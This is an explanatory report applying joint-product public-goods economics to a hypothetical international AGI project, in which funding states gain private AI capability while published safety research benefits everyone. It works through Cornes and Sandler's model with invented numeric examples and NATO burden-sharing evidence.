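# Joint-product models of an AGI project: private capability and public safety from one investment

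## Why one project might supply both a private and a public good

Joint products are two or more outputs of the same activity. A farmer who raises a steer gets both meat and a hide, and cannot raise the hide alone. Economists have applied the idea to public goods by asking what happens when one output belongs to whoever paid and the other benefits everybody. An international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could produce both kinds of output. Its AI systems would be valuable to the states that funded it, and its researchers' findings on making such systems less dangerous would be useful to every country once published. A state might then pay for the project only to get the systems, and also supply the rest of the world with safety knowledge.

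### Public goods, club goods and mixtures

Two properties sort most goods. A good is rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable when its supplier can keep it from people who do not pay or join. A loaf of bread is both, which makes it a private good. An academic journal behind a paywall is excludable but not rival: the publisher can lock out non-subscribers, yet a thousand subscribers can read the same article without using it up. Economists call this a club good, a benefit that members share among themselves and withhold from everyone else. (Fish in the open sea are the reverse case. Nobody can keep other boats away, and every catch leaves fewer fish.)

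A pure public good is neither rival nor excludable. Town-wide mosquito control comes close, because it also protects households that refuse to pay, and protecting them leaves their neighbours no less protected. The economist James Buchanan argued in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter of his 1968 book on the subject, that no real good fits the definition exactly. A fire station serves everybody in town, but it protects the house next door better than the house at the far end. Buchanan concluded that a community has to choose the mix of benefits as well as the amount. It must decide where to put the station, or whether to train its police to break up riots or to catch safecrackers.

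Later economists used "impure public good" more specifically, to mean an activity that yields both a private benefit to whoever pays for it and a benefit to everyone. Shade-grown coffee is a standard example. The buyer gets coffee, and the trees that shade the crop shelter migratory birds, which pleases bird lovers who never bought the coffee. The trees shelter the birds whether the buyer cares about them or only likes the taste.

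### Why states underfund a pure public good

Suppose a programme of safety research costs 100 and is worth 30 to each of ten states. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Together the states value it at 300, so they would all gain by splitting the cost evenly. No state will buy it alone, because it would pay 100 for a benefit of 30. Each would also be happy to let the others pay, since it would still receive its 30. Enjoying a public good while leaving the cost to others is called free riding.

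In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser (1966) analyzed free riding in small groups of countries. A handful of countries will usually provide some of a public good, whereas members of very large groups typically provide none because each one's share of the benefit is tiny. But each country in a small group pays only until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that country, ignoring its value to the others. The total therefore falls short of what would be best for the group.

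The shortfall is also uneven across members. Olson and Zeckhauser imagined an alliance between Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis wants a large army for itself, and that army gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought on its own. In the simplest version of the model, Little Atlantis therefore spends nothing. The pattern in NATO was milder. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14 members listed, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-tailed test, though the sample is small.

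Several authors have applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue that markets may underprovide safety because a developer bears the whole cost of a safety measure but captures only part of the benefit, and that countries face the same incentive. They also raise the Big Atlantis possibility, that a great power might find safety worth paying for by itself. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the reasoning more narrowly, to the difficult test sets used to measure what the most advanced models can do. Once a test set becomes a public standard, regulators, customers and rival laboratories can all rely on it, so whoever paid to write it recovers only a fraction of its value. Neither paper measures the size of the shortfall in safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*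 (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from many countries, reports a gap and calls for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities.

"Safety" covers several kinds of good. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the knowledge that safety research produces, which often behaves like a public good, from the computing power, money and specialised staff it uses, which are rival and excludable. Even the knowledge becomes public only when somebody releases it. A method for inspecting a model's internals, for example, can be protected as intellectual property for some time before it spreads.

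### The proposal

The usual remedies for underfunding of a public good are taxes or binding quotas, but no body can tax sovereign states. The joint-product proposal relies on states' self-interest instead. States fund a project to obtain frontier capability, and the same spending produces safety knowledge for all.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, defines an international AGI project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and meaningfully oversee. Forethought defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, and more cheaply. It mainly considers a project run by a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. The project is hypothetical, but Forethought argues for planning one now because some event could suddenly shift political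 opinion in favour of it.

Such a project would have two outputs. The capability output is the use of the project's AI systems and the income from them. The safety output is knowledge and methods that make advanced AI less dangerous, available to everyone once published. Calling the capability output "private" simplifies slightly. Systems that all members can use and outsiders cannot are a club good, while a licence or revenue stream that one member keeps for itself is strictly private. The proposal requires that a state which pays nothing gets none of the capability output.

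*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) sketches a similar arrangement, in which an international project devoted to safety research would publish its safety findings. To encourage states to join, the project would let members collectively own its commercially valuable innovations or license them cheaply. In the joint-product proposal, by contrast, members join to gain capability.

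### Three claims that need separate evidence

The proposal rests on three claims, and it is easy to hear support for one of them as support for all.

One condition for a project to supply both a private and a public good is that the same work produces them. Suppose a project costs 100 and produces safety research worth 30 to each of ten states, along with capability worth 80 to the state that pays. That state gets 110 for its 100, so it funds the project, and the other nine get the safety research for free. But if a company sells the same capability without the safety research for 60, the state gains 20 by buying from the company and only 10 by funding the project. It then has no reason to fund the project, and nobody gets the safety research.

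Blomquist and colleagues partly support the idea of common work. They note that some important safety measures may also advance capabilities, and that others may require advanced capabilities to carry out. This is evidence of overlap, but it does not show that a project aimed at building capability will automatically produce safety knowledge, because a laboratory could train a stronger model and learn little about how to control it.

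The proposal also requires that members can withhold the capability. If it leaks to all ten states, a state that waits for someone else to pay receives the full 110 for free, and the free-rider problem returns with more to gain from waiting. Current AI systems seem suited to this requirement. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) classifies large language models as non-rival but excludable: one model can serve millions of users at a low extra cost for each, and its owner decides who gets access. Governments can add their own barriers, and Blomquist and colleagues cite American moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad. But controlling access to a running system is easier than controlling the ideas behind it, and a project with staff from many countries would have to protect both.

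These two requirements are in some tension. The more safety work and capability work overlap, the harder it becomes to publish the safety work while withholding the capability work. Blomquist and colleagues note that states may want to keep safety tools to themselves when the tools also confer a technological advantage, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. The overlap that makes the proposal attractive could therefore also reduce the public good it supplies.

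The remaining claim is that the capability must be valuable enough to its buyers to cover the cost of the safety research. If the capability were worth 60 instead of 80, the payer would get 90 for 100 and would decline, although the ten states together would have gained 260 after the cost. Even a project that goes ahead may stop too early. Suppose the capability is worth 80, and spending a second 100 would produce half as much of everything. The payer would get 55 from it and refuse, although the ten states together would have gained 90 after the cost. A private benefit can lead a state to spend more, but its spending may still be well below the level that would be best for all.

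### Where the theory came from

The idea began as a qualification in Olson and Zeckhauser's article. Their basic model assumed that an ally's army only protects the alliance, but they conceded that armies also serve purely national ends. Their example was Portugal, whose troops were fighting an independence movement in Angola and might also be adding to NATO's total strength. Where such national benefits are important, they reasoned, allies will maintain larger forces and the shortfall will shrink. Their table fits this fairly well. Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 countries but spent 7.7% of its national product on defence, a larger share than any member except the United States. They also concluded, oddly, that an alliance whose members distrust one another may end up with more forces than a harmonious one, because each member is also arming against its allies, though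 it will coordinate those forces less well.

*Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) presents a general model in which a buyer pays for one thing and receives a private and a public benefit from it in fixed proportions. A pure public good is the special case where the private benefit is zero. Cornes and Sandler preferred "easy riding" to "free riding" because most members of a group contribute something, but too little. They found that several accepted results about public goods depend on the absence of a private benefit. With joint products, for example, underfunding need not get worse as a group grows, and members need not cut back when others give more. *The Comparative Static Properties of the Impure Public Good Model* (Cornes and Sandler, 1994) sets out how contributions respond to prices, incomes and the gifts of others, and confirms that one member's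 contribution can rise with everybody else's even without a change in income.

Economists still tested the model mainly on defence. In their 1984 article, Cornes and Sandler drew on work by Sandler and James Murdoch that divided an ally's forces by function. Nuclear weapons deter an attack on any member, and adding an ally does not weaken the deterrence. Conventional troops, by contrast, are spread more thinly along a longer front, and the country that owns them can take them home. Sandler and Hartley (2001), in *Economics of alliances*, reviewed later studies and concluded that how allies share the burden depends on military doctrine, weapons technology, perceived threats and who belongs to the alliance.

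Cornes and Sandler suggested applying the model to charity, because donors get some private satisfaction from giving, and a literature on "warm-glow" giving developed that idea. Environmental economists applied the model to green consumption and climate policy. *The Private Provision of International Impure Public Goods* describes a game-theoretic study by Pittel and Rübbelke in which countries that cut greenhouse gases also clean up their own air, and counting this local benefit improves the outcome of climate negotiations.

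| Activity | Benefit to whoever pays | Benefit to all |
|---|---|---|
| An ally's military spending | Control of its own territory and colonies | Deterrence of a common enemy |
| Giving to charity | The donor's satisfaction | Relief of need, which others also value |
| Buying shade-grown coffee | Coffee | Habitat for tropical wildlife |
| Cutting fossil-fuel use | Cleaner local air | A more stable climate |
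| Funding an AGI project (an application of the theory) | Use of the AI systems and their earnings | Published safety knowledge |

The last row is this report's own extension of the model from armies and coffee to AGI, since no published work appears to set out a formal joint-product model of an AGI project. The extension departs from the original model in at least two ways. Cornes and Sandler fixed the proportions in which the two benefits arrive, whereas the members of an AGI project would choose how much of the budget to reserve for safety, much as Buchanan's town chooses where to put its fire station. They also assumed that both outputs are good things to have, as a neighbour's cleaner air is, but a neighbour's AGI might be a threat.

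## One contribution with two outputs: the basic model

In Cornes and Sandler's 1984 model, a buyer decides how much of a single good to purchase. For an AGI project, the buyer is a state and the good is its contribution, q. Each unit of q costs p. It yields β units of capability for the state that paid and γ units of safety for every state. β and γ are constants, so a state cannot get more safety from a unit by accepting less capability. The state spends the rest of its money on everything else it wants.

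Each state cares about its other spending, its own capability (βq) and total safety, which is the γq it produces plus whatever the other states produce. It takes the others' contributions as given when it chooses its own. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no state can do better by changing only its own contribution.

### What one state chooses

A state thinking about one more unit of q has to give up p of other spending. In return it gets β units of capability and γ units of safety. Let v be its marginal value of capability, meaning the other spending it would sacrifice for one more unit, and let s be its marginal value of safety. The state goes on buying while the return exceeds the price, and stops where

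p = βv + γs.

A state stops contributing because v and s, the values it places on further capability and safety, normally fall as it gets more of each. Suppose a unit costs 10 and yields 2 units of capability and 1 of safety. A state that values further capability at 4 and further safety at 2 has bought enough, because 2 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 10. A state with no interest in safety (s = 0) would still contribute if it valued capability at more than 5, and each unit it bought would produce as much safety as a unit bought by any other state.

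If β is zero, the model reduces to the pure public good, where a state buys only until p = γs. The two models differ only in the term βv, which depends on a state getting more capability when it pays more. If all members got the same access whatever they paid, each would be tempted to let the others pay.

### What would be best for all of them

One more unit of q gives capability to one state and safety to all n of them. The group as a whole should therefore count v once and add up everybody's s:

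p = βv + γ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

The rule of adding up everyone's valuation comes from a 1954 article by the economist Paul Samuelson, and *An Impure Theory of Public Expenditure* (Chan and Dinelli, 2017) applies it to impure public goods. In the illustration above, ten states that each value safety at 2 would together get 8 + 20 = 28 from a unit that costs 10, so they should buy more, but none of them will do so alone.

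Cornes and Sandler proposed measuring the gap by dividing the amount buyers choose separately by the amount that would be best for them as a group. They called this an index of easy riding; "provision ratio" is a plainer name. It runs from 0 to 1, and a low value means extensive easy riding.

### Ten states with an invented project

An example with ten identical states shows how the private output affects the ratio. The example is not from Cornes and Sandler, and its numbers are invented. A state that contributes q bears a cost of q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. Each unit gives the contributing state capability worth a, and gives each of the ten states safety worth 1.

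A state deciding alone gains a + 1 from each extra unit it contributes, so it contributes until q = a + 1. The ten states together gain a + 10 from each extra unit, so their combined payoff is highest when each contributes q = a + 10.

| Worth of capability per unit (a) | Each state alone | Joint best for each | Provision ratio | Shortfall per state | Total safety supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
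| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 | 55% | 9 | 110 |
| 90 | 91 | 100 | 91% | 9 | 910 |

Valuable capability raises the supply of safety from 10 to 910 and the provision ratio from 10% to 91%, but each state still contributes 9 units too few. The value of capability enters the state's own calculation and the joint one in the same way, so it raises both contributions equally. The benefit to the other nine states enters only the joint calculation, and capability gives a state no reason to count it, so the states free ride as much as before.

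Cornes and Sandler warned against reading their index as a measure of welfare, and the example shows why. Each state loses 40.5 in net benefit from the shortfall, whatever the value of a. The states get only 19% of the possible gain when a = 0 and over 99% when a = 90. But an agreement that fixed the shortfall would be worth 405 to the ten states in both cases, so a high provision ratio is a poor reason not to negotiate one.

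The constant shortfall of 9 depends partly on the shape of the cost curve. If marginal cost were q² instead of q, the shortfall would shrink from about 2.2 units at a = 0 to about 0.5 at a = 90. Each state would still ignore the 9 of benefit that each unit brings to others, but marginal cost would rise more steeply at larger quantities, so ignoring that benefit would reduce the quantity by less.

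### Who pays begins to matter

*A network approach to welfare* (King, 2019) summarises two results about pure public goods from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986). Contributors supply too little, and moving income between contributors changes nothing as long as the same people keep contributing. Economists call the second result neutrality.

*Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) derives this result from a contributor's budget, in which other spending plus its own contribution equals its income. Adding everyone else's contributions to both sides shows that other spending plus the total public good equals income plus what others give. A contributor who cares only about other spending and the total therefore cares only about the sum of its income and others' gifts. If it loses 10 of income and the recipient gives 10 more, that sum is unchanged. It then cuts its own contribution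 by 10, which leaves everyone's other spending and the total public good as they were.

Cornes and Hartley use preferences that make this easy to check. Each contributor maximizes the product of its other spending and the total public good. Suppose state A has an income of 48 and state B has an income of 60 (again, invented figures). A contributes 12 and B contributes 24, for a total of 36. After a transfer of 10 from A to B, A contributes 2 and B contributes 34. The total is still 36, and each state still spends 36 on other things.

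Neutrality fails once A's contribution also buys it capability. Suppose A now maximizes the product of its other spending, total safety and its own capability, while B still cares only about other spending and safety. At the original incomes, A contributes 30 and B contributes 15, for a total of 45. After the same transfer of 10 from A to B, A cuts its contribution by about 7 instead of 10, because B's spending can replace the safety A gives up but not the capability. B adds nearly 9, and the total rises to 46.4. A transfer of 10 from B to A would lower it to 43.9. Money adds more to safety here when it goes to B, which has no private motive, because A will keep contributing anyway to gain capability. With other preferences, the direction could differ.

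Cornes and Sandler used this failure to defend an argument by Amartya Sen. Sen had suggested that a developing country should favour investment projects whose income goes to people who save a lot, because everyone has an interest in provision for future generations and so leaves the saving to others. Peter Warr objected that if saving is a pure public good, redistributing income can't change the total saved. Cornes and Sandler replied that Sen's argument can work if people also save for private reasons. Members of an AGI project would also have private as well as public reasons to contribute, so a rule that shifted costs from one member to another could change how much safety research got done, even if their combined budgets stayed the same.

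Later work has found several other reasons neutrality can fail. Cornes and Hartley show that neutrality fails even for a pure public good if some contributors can supply the good more cheaply than others. Moving income to the cheaper supplier then raises the total supply and leaves every contributor better off. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* models donors who enjoy the act of giving, and derives conditions under which neutrality holds despite this private benefit. Brumme, Buchholz and Rübbelke (2023), in *The purity of impure public goods*, show that the impure model can be rewritten as a pure one, and use the conversion to explain why transfers matter. The 2021 working paper of the same title adds that the conversion requires certain conditions on preferences.

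### Larger groups

Free riding is usually expected to get worse as a group grows, and in the ten-state example it does, with or without capability. With n states, each state still contributes a + 1, but the joint best rises to a + n because each unit benefits more states. If a = 10, the provision ratio drops from 55% for ten states to 10% for a hundred.

Cornes and Sandler described two ways a larger group could do relatively better. Extra safety could make a state willing to pay more for capability, or people could eventually have all they want of the public good, which economists call satiation.

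We can add satiation to the example by assuming that safety is worth 1 per unit to each state until the total reaches 500, and nothing after that, with a still equal to 10. The provision ratio is 55% with ten states and 44% with twenty, then rises to 88% with forty and 100% with fifty. With fifty states, purchases of capability alone produce all the safety anybody wants, so no state can free ride. Satiation can also lead to full provision of a pure public good, but with a = 0 that would take 500 states.

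No one knows whether AI safety research behaves like this. It might if a finite body of knowledge were enough to make advanced systems safe. But if each new generation of systems brought new problems, the figure of 500 would keep rising.

### Prices, incomes and other states' contributions

In their 1994 article, Cornes and Sandler expressed a buyer's responses, including the response to a change in the proportions of the two outputs, in terms of two familiar quantities. These are how demand changes with income, and how demand changes with price when income is adjusted to leave the buyer no better or worse off.

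In the ten-state example, a subsidy of 2 per unit raises each state's contribution by 2, and a subsidy of 9 raises it to the joint best. But when only one contributor's cost falls, that contributor can end up worse off. Cornes and Hartley give a pure public good example with four contributors, three of whom face a unit cost of 1. If the fourth also has a cost of 1, its payoff is 0.64. If its cost halves, the others stop contributing and its payoff drops to 0.5. A state with a strong AI industry might worry that the others could likewise leave the safety research to it. A private output should reduce this problem, because the state that buys more also gets more capability.

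When a pure public good has many contributors, extra income raises the total contribution only slightly, because each gift leads the others to cut back by nearly as much. Suppose each contributor, acting alone, would put half of any extra income into the good. Cornes and Hartley calculate that if ten such contributors receive one more dollar between them, the total rises by only 1/11 of a dollar. With a hundred contributors, it rises by 1/101 of a dollar.

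Joint production weakens this cutting back. When another state produces more safety, the effect on the recipient is partly like a rise in income. But safety from abroad comes without the capability that the recipient's own spending on q would also have bought. The recipient still wants that capability and can get it only by continuing to contribute.

The 1984 article has a formula for the size of the response. Leave out income effects and any interaction between the values of the two outputs, and let both states produce the same safety per unit. Then each unit contributed by the other state displaces this much of one's own:

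γ²S / (β²K + γ²S)

Here S is the rate at which the marginal value of safety falls as safety increases, and K is the same rate for capability. With β = 0 the fraction is 1, so displacement is complete for a pure public good. With β = γ, the fraction is one half if K = S and one quarter if K = 3S. In the ten-state example it is zero, because safety there is always worth 1 per unit however much the others provide. The response can turn positive when more safety raises the value of capability.

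Displacement can also lead identical buyers to contribute unequally. Cornes and Sandler show that two such buyers may settle into an arrangement where one contributes most of the total and the other contributes little, with each responding sensibly to the other's contribution. If two equally rich members of an AGI project paid very different amounts, that alone wouldn't show that one of them cared less about safety.

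### Assumptions that an AGI project strains

Fixed proportions are the least realistic part of the model, since the members of an AGI project would partly choose β and γ. A state making that choice alone would again ignore the other nine states' benefit from safety, so it would have reason to tilt the project towards capability as well as to contribute too little.

The model also suits a large number of small buyers, who can each reasonably ignore their influence on the others. Cornes and Sandler admitted that this behaviour is hard to justify with only two buyers. Few states could pay for a frontier AI project, and they would watch one another closely. That could help, because if each state expected the others to match its contribution, each would choose the amount that is best for the group. Cornes and Sandler wondered whether small groups might encourage this expectation, but called the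 question unexplored.

Large buyers also move prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on the assumption that contributors ignore their effect on the relative price of private goods. Without that assumption, neutrality can fail even if all countries are identical. If a government's contribution required enough chips to raise their price, it would affect other states through the chip market as well as through safety research.

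The basic model also assumes that buyers know what they are getting, but a state funding AGI would have to commit money before anyone knew whether the project would work. *Green consumption* studies an impure public good whose buyers are uncertain about it and differ in how much they fear the worst outcome. Pessimism reduces both the amount they buy and the socially optimal amount, so it is no longer straightforward to say how far separate choices fall short of that optimum.

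Unknown values also make the shortfall harder to repair. Chan and Dinelli design a scheme in which participants subsidise one another's purchases, with no net cost to a central authority. In the ten-state example, each state would pay every other state 1 for each unit the recipient contributed. Each state would therefore receive 9 per unit from the other nine and would choose a + 10, the joint best. Since the states are identical, the payments would cancel out.

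Chan and Dinelli acknowledge that whoever sets the payments needs full information about preferences, but states would have good reason to lie about theirs. With a = 10, an honest state pays 180 to the other nine. If it falsely claims to place no value on safety, it pays nothing and loses only 9, because the others each contribute one unit less. Wichman (2016), in *Incentives, green preferences, and private provision of impure public goods*, finds arrangements that reach the optimum and give buyers no reason to misreport, including one in which a regulator can enforce a separate contract with each buyer. Sovereign states would first have to agree to create such a regulator.

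## When safety makes capability more valuable to its owner

A government might own a very capable AI system but not trust it to run a power grid. If researchers abroad published a reliable way to predict the system's behavior, the government could use it for that job, and a more capable system would be worth more to the government than before. Capability and safety would then be complements in use, meaning that more safety raises what a state would pay for more capability. If more safety lowered that amount, the two would be substitutes.

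In the basic model, a state tends to contribute less when others contribute more, because their safety research replaces some of its own. Complementarity gives the state a reason to contribute more, because the others' research makes it want more capability, which it can get only through its own contribution.

Cornes and Sandler borrow their test for complements from the economist John Hicks. In the test, a buyer receives more of the public good and gives up just enough other spending to be no better off. If the buyer would now pay more for an extra unit of the private good, the two goods are complements. The cut in other spending matters because people who feel richer may be willing to pay more for everything.

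### The slope of the reaction curve

A reaction curve shows how much one state contributes for each amount the others contribute. It slopes down if the state contributes less as the others contribute more, and up if it contributes more.

The slope follows from the rule that a state stops contributing where p = βv + γs. Suppose another state contributes one more unit, which adds γ to total safety. This changes the value of the first state's own next unit in two ways:

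- Safety becomes less scarce. If S is the rate at which its marginal value falls, s drops by γS. The next contribution contains γ units of safety, so it loses γ × γS in value.
- Capability becomes more useful. If each extra unit of safety raises v by X, v rises by γX. The next contribution contains β units of capability, so it gains β × γX.

Leaving income effects aside, the state contributes more if the gain is bigger than the loss. Dividing both by γ gives Cornes and Sandler's condition for an upward slope:

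βX > γS.

Complementarity only requires X to be positive, so it does not guarantee an upward slope. The condition is easier to meet when a contribution adds a lot of capability (high β) and when states are far from having enough safety (low S).

The size of the response also depends on K, the rate at which capability's own marginal value falls. For each unit the other state contributes, the first state changes its contribution by

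γ(βX − γS) / (β²K + γ²S − 2βγX).

Suppose that β = 2, γ = 1 and K = S = 1 (all invented numbers). With no cross effect (X = 0), the state cuts its contribution by 0.2 for each unit the other state contributes. At X = 0.5 it doesn't respond at all, and at X = 0.75 it adds 0.25 per unit. Cornes and Sandler's assumptions about preferences require X² to be smaller than K × S, so X must stay below 1 here. If β were 1 instead of 2, the response would slope upward only if X were above 1, which those assumptions rule out.

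Income effects can also produce an upward slope. Free safety from abroad makes a state better off, and it may spend some of that gain on the project. Olson and Zeckhauser thought something close to this happened in the Second World War. The allied strength protecting Britain grew between 1941 and 1944 as the United States mobilised, yet Britain maintained or even increased its own war effort. They suggested that in an emergency a country may put everything it gains from an ally's help back into defence.

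### When contributions could spiral

If every state gives more whenever the others do, their contributions might never settle down. Cornes and Sandler assume that each state moves gradually towards the amount it would choose given what the others are contributing now. With n identical states, an equilibrium is then stable if

−1 < ω < 1/(n − 1),

where ω is a state's response to one more unit from one other member.

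Suppose all n states give one unit more than the equilibrium amount. Each sees n − 1 extra units from the others, so it wants to give (n − 1)ω more than its equilibrium amount. The states return to equilibrium if that is less than one unit and keep raising their contributions if it is more. The upper limit on ω is therefore 1/(n − 1), which is 1 for two states, 0.25 for five and 0.11 for ten, so a response that is stable in a small group can be unstable in a larger one. The response of 0.25 in the illustration above would be stable among four states but not among five.

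Below the lower limit, two identical states each cut their contribution by more than one unit for every unit the other adds, so a small difference between them grows until one pays for most of the project. If their reaction curves instead slope upward everywhere, the two states can only settle on equal contributions.

### Higher contributions and a wider gap

It is tempting to conclude that complementarity cures free riding. An invented example with five identical states shows why it may not. Each state has the payoff

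2q + Z + kqZ − q²/2,

where Z is the total contributed by all five. One unit of q gives its owner one unit of capability and gives everyone one unit of safety. Capability is worth 2 per unit before any cross effect, safety is worth 1, and q²/2 is the cost. The term kqZ links the two outputs, because the value of another unit of capability is now 2 + kZ. The outputs are complements if k is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

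A state deciding alone gains 3 + k(Z + q) from another unit and pays q for it. Since all five states choose the same amount, Z = 5q, which gives q = 3/(1 − 6k). If the states maximise their combined payoff, each contributes 7/(1 − 10k).

| k | Each state alone | Joint best for each | Provision ratio | Total safety when states decide alone | Payoff each state forgoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 43% | 15 | 8.0 |
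| 0.05 (complements) | 4.29 | 14 | 31% | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| −0.05 (substitutes) | 2.31 | 4.67 | 49% | 11.5 | 4.2 |

Complementarity raises each contribution from 3 to 4.29 and the supply of safety by more than two fifths. But the best amount for the group doubles, so the provision ratio falls from 43% to 31%. The ratio is highest when capability and safety are substitutes, even though that case supplies the least safety.

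The gap widens because a unit of safety now makes all five states' capability more useful, but the state that adds it counts only the improvement in its own. A unit is worth 4 to the other four states together at k = 0, and 4.86 at k = 0.05 when each state contributes 4.29. This value keeps rising as they contribute more.

The states are still better off with complements. Each gets a payoff of 25.4 when deciding alone, compared with 16.5 at k = 0. The wider gap makes an agreement to contribute more worth nearly three times as much to them, so complementarity strengthens the case for negotiating one.

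These results depend on the formula, in which safety's own marginal value never falls (S = 0). That violates Cornes and Sandler's upper limit on X and makes the reaction curve slope upward for any positive k. If safety's marginal value fell by 0.1 with each extra unit of safety, the curve for k = 0.05 would slope downward even though the outputs were complements. The formula also stops making sense when complementarity is strong, because the joint best grows without limit as k approaches 0.1.

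Cornes and Sandler diagrammed a more hopeful case. As the group grows from two members to four, each member contributes more and the jointly optimal contribution per member eventually falls, so the provision ratio improves. Whether the ratio improves or worsens depends on how quickly the cross effect changes as contributions grow, and economists rarely know people's preferences in that much detail.

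### Is safety a complement to AGI or a substitute for it?

The arguments here apply Cornes and Sandler's theory to AGI, and no one has measured the cross effect.

Capability and safety may be complements because the value of an AI system depends on which jobs its owner will trust it with. Suppose a ministry uses a system to draft decisions on benefit claims but has an official check every one. If published research showed how to tell when the system was likely to go wrong, the ministry could check far fewer decisions and use the system for far more claims. An increase in capability would then save the ministry more money than it would have before. In the model, the cross effect is the same in both directions, so greater capability also makes safety knowledge more valuable. A state with a powerful system has more to lose if the system misbehaves, so it should value that knowledge more than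 a state with a weak one.

This argument requires the published methods to work on the owner's own system. It also suggests that the complementarity between safety and capability could fade, because once a state trusts its systems with every job it has in mind, further safety research no longer makes them more useful.

The outputs could instead be substitutes if a state wants advanced AI mainly for protection. For example, it may want strong systems to detect attacks on its networks by others' badly controlled AI and to repair the damage. If safety research made everyone's AI more reliable, there would be fewer attacks, and the state would value defensive capability less. Safety research by others would then weaken both of the state's reasons to contribute, safety and capability.

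One state can have both motives. Its finance ministry may want cheaper administration while its defence ministry worries about runaway AI systems abroad. Complementarity seems the better assumption for states mainly interested in economic use, but a serious AI accident could shift their focus to defence just when the need for safety research is most obvious.

Rivalry can also make a state's reaction curve slope upward, as strong complementarity does, but for a more worrying reason. When another state contributes more, it gains capability as well as producing more safety. A state that feels threatened by that capability may contribute more just to keep up, even if safety doesn't make its own systems more valuable.

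### Evidence from NATO

Economists have looked hardest for these reactions in NATO. If allies' armies produced only deterrence, each ally would spend less as the others spent more, and small members would rely on large ones.

Olson and Zeckhauser's data fit the second prediction. The correlation between the size of an ally's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.64 in 1960 and 0.49 in 1964, and the 1964 pattern remained when they held income per head constant. The evidence from foreign aid was more mixed. The correlation between a donor's national income and the share it gave in aid was 0.77 in 1960, but data for 12 donors in 1962 showed a correlation of 0.44, which was not statistically significant. They suspected that even small countries had a private reason to give aid because of their interests in particular regions, such as former colonies.

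These comparisons have a serious weakness. *Free-riding in alliances* objects that large countries have wider military interests and might spend a bigger share of their income on defence with or without allies. Data from a single year also can't show how one country responds when another changes its budget.

#### A change of doctrine

Murdoch and Sandler (1982) studied those responses in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of NATO*, refining the joint-product model for nuclear alliances and estimating spending equations for 12 allies. In their model, an ally's response depends on whether its defence outputs are complements or substitutes and on how its defence spending changes with income.

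Their 1984 study used a change in NATO's doctrine. In the 1950s and for most of the 1960s, NATO relied on massive retaliation, the threat to answer a Soviet attack with an all-out nuclear strike. European allies could shelter behind the American arsenal. In December 1967 the alliance formally adopted flexible response, which meant first meeting an attack with forces suited to its scale while keeping the option to escalate. Europeans now had to expect conventional fighting on their own soil. Cornes and Sandler explain that the new doctrine made conventional and nuclear forces complementary, since the plan needed both. They date its introduction to 1973, and the prediction was that allies' reaction curves would become less negative, or even positive, after that year.

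Cornes and Sandler report that tests on nine allies strongly supported the prediction, though Sandler co-wrote both papers. Harrison (2019) separately summarizes the results in *The Cold War*, a set of university lecture slides. Allies without nuclear weapons tended to spend more when the nuclear powers did, and after 1974 the spending of members other than the United States showed more complementarity.

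Harrison instead reads that last finding as a sign that these countries treated one another more as rivals than as allies. His rule is that two countries are behaving as allies if one cuts its military spending when the other raises it, and as rivals if both raise it. But under Cornes and Sandler's theory, loyal allies can also raise their spending together if conventional and nuclear forces work better in combination. Both explanations predict that budgets rise together, so budget data alone can't distinguish them. The timing only modestly supports complementarity, because spending shifted several years after NATO formally adopted the doctrine. Armies may take years to adjust to a new plan, but a before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed in the 1970s, including how threatening the Soviet Union looked to all the allies.

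#### Did the allies cooperate?

Another test, in Sandler and Murdoch's *Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?* (1990), used data on ten allies from 1956 to 1987 to compare two ways the allies might have made their decisions. In Nash-Cournot behaviour, each ally decides separately, as the basic model assumes. In Lindahl behaviour, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, allies share the cost according to what each gains from a further unit, which leads to the best amount for the group. The data supported the Nash-Cournot version for five of the ten allies and the Lindahl version for none.

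*Nash-Cournot or Lindahl Behavior?* also compared a model in which military spending yields only a shared benefit with one in which it yields private benefits too. The joint-product model did better for all ten allies. Finus and Rübbelke (2008), in *Coalition Formation and the Ancillary Benefits of Climate Policy*, call this the more important finding. The result is good evidence that countries pay for public goods partly to get private ones, but weaker evidence for complementarity, since a joint-product model can fit well even if neither benefit affects the other's value.

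Other researchers disagree about whether NATO allies cooperate. *Burden sharing in NATO* (2003) models NATO's decisions as a cooperative game and cites a 1991 study by Gonzalez and Mehay that found more support for a cooperative view of the allies than for Olson and Zeckhauser's. A master's thesis by van Dam (2025) covers European members from 1960 to 2024 and accounts for distance from Moscow. Its year-by-year regressions fit non-cooperative behaviour, with wealthier members paying disproportionately more, but the thesis finds no stable long-run relationship between an ally's share of total GDP and its defence burden.

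#### Later tests and older alliances

*Free-riding in alliances* tries to avoid the problem of large countries' wider interests by studying the growth of military spending rather than its level. It estimates how each smaller ally's spending growth from 1956 to 1988 responded to growth in American spending and to Soviet spending growing faster than American spending. The great majority of the smaller allies were free riders. However, the bigger ones among them free rode no less than the smallest, which contradicts Olson and Zeckhauser's claim that free riding depends on size.

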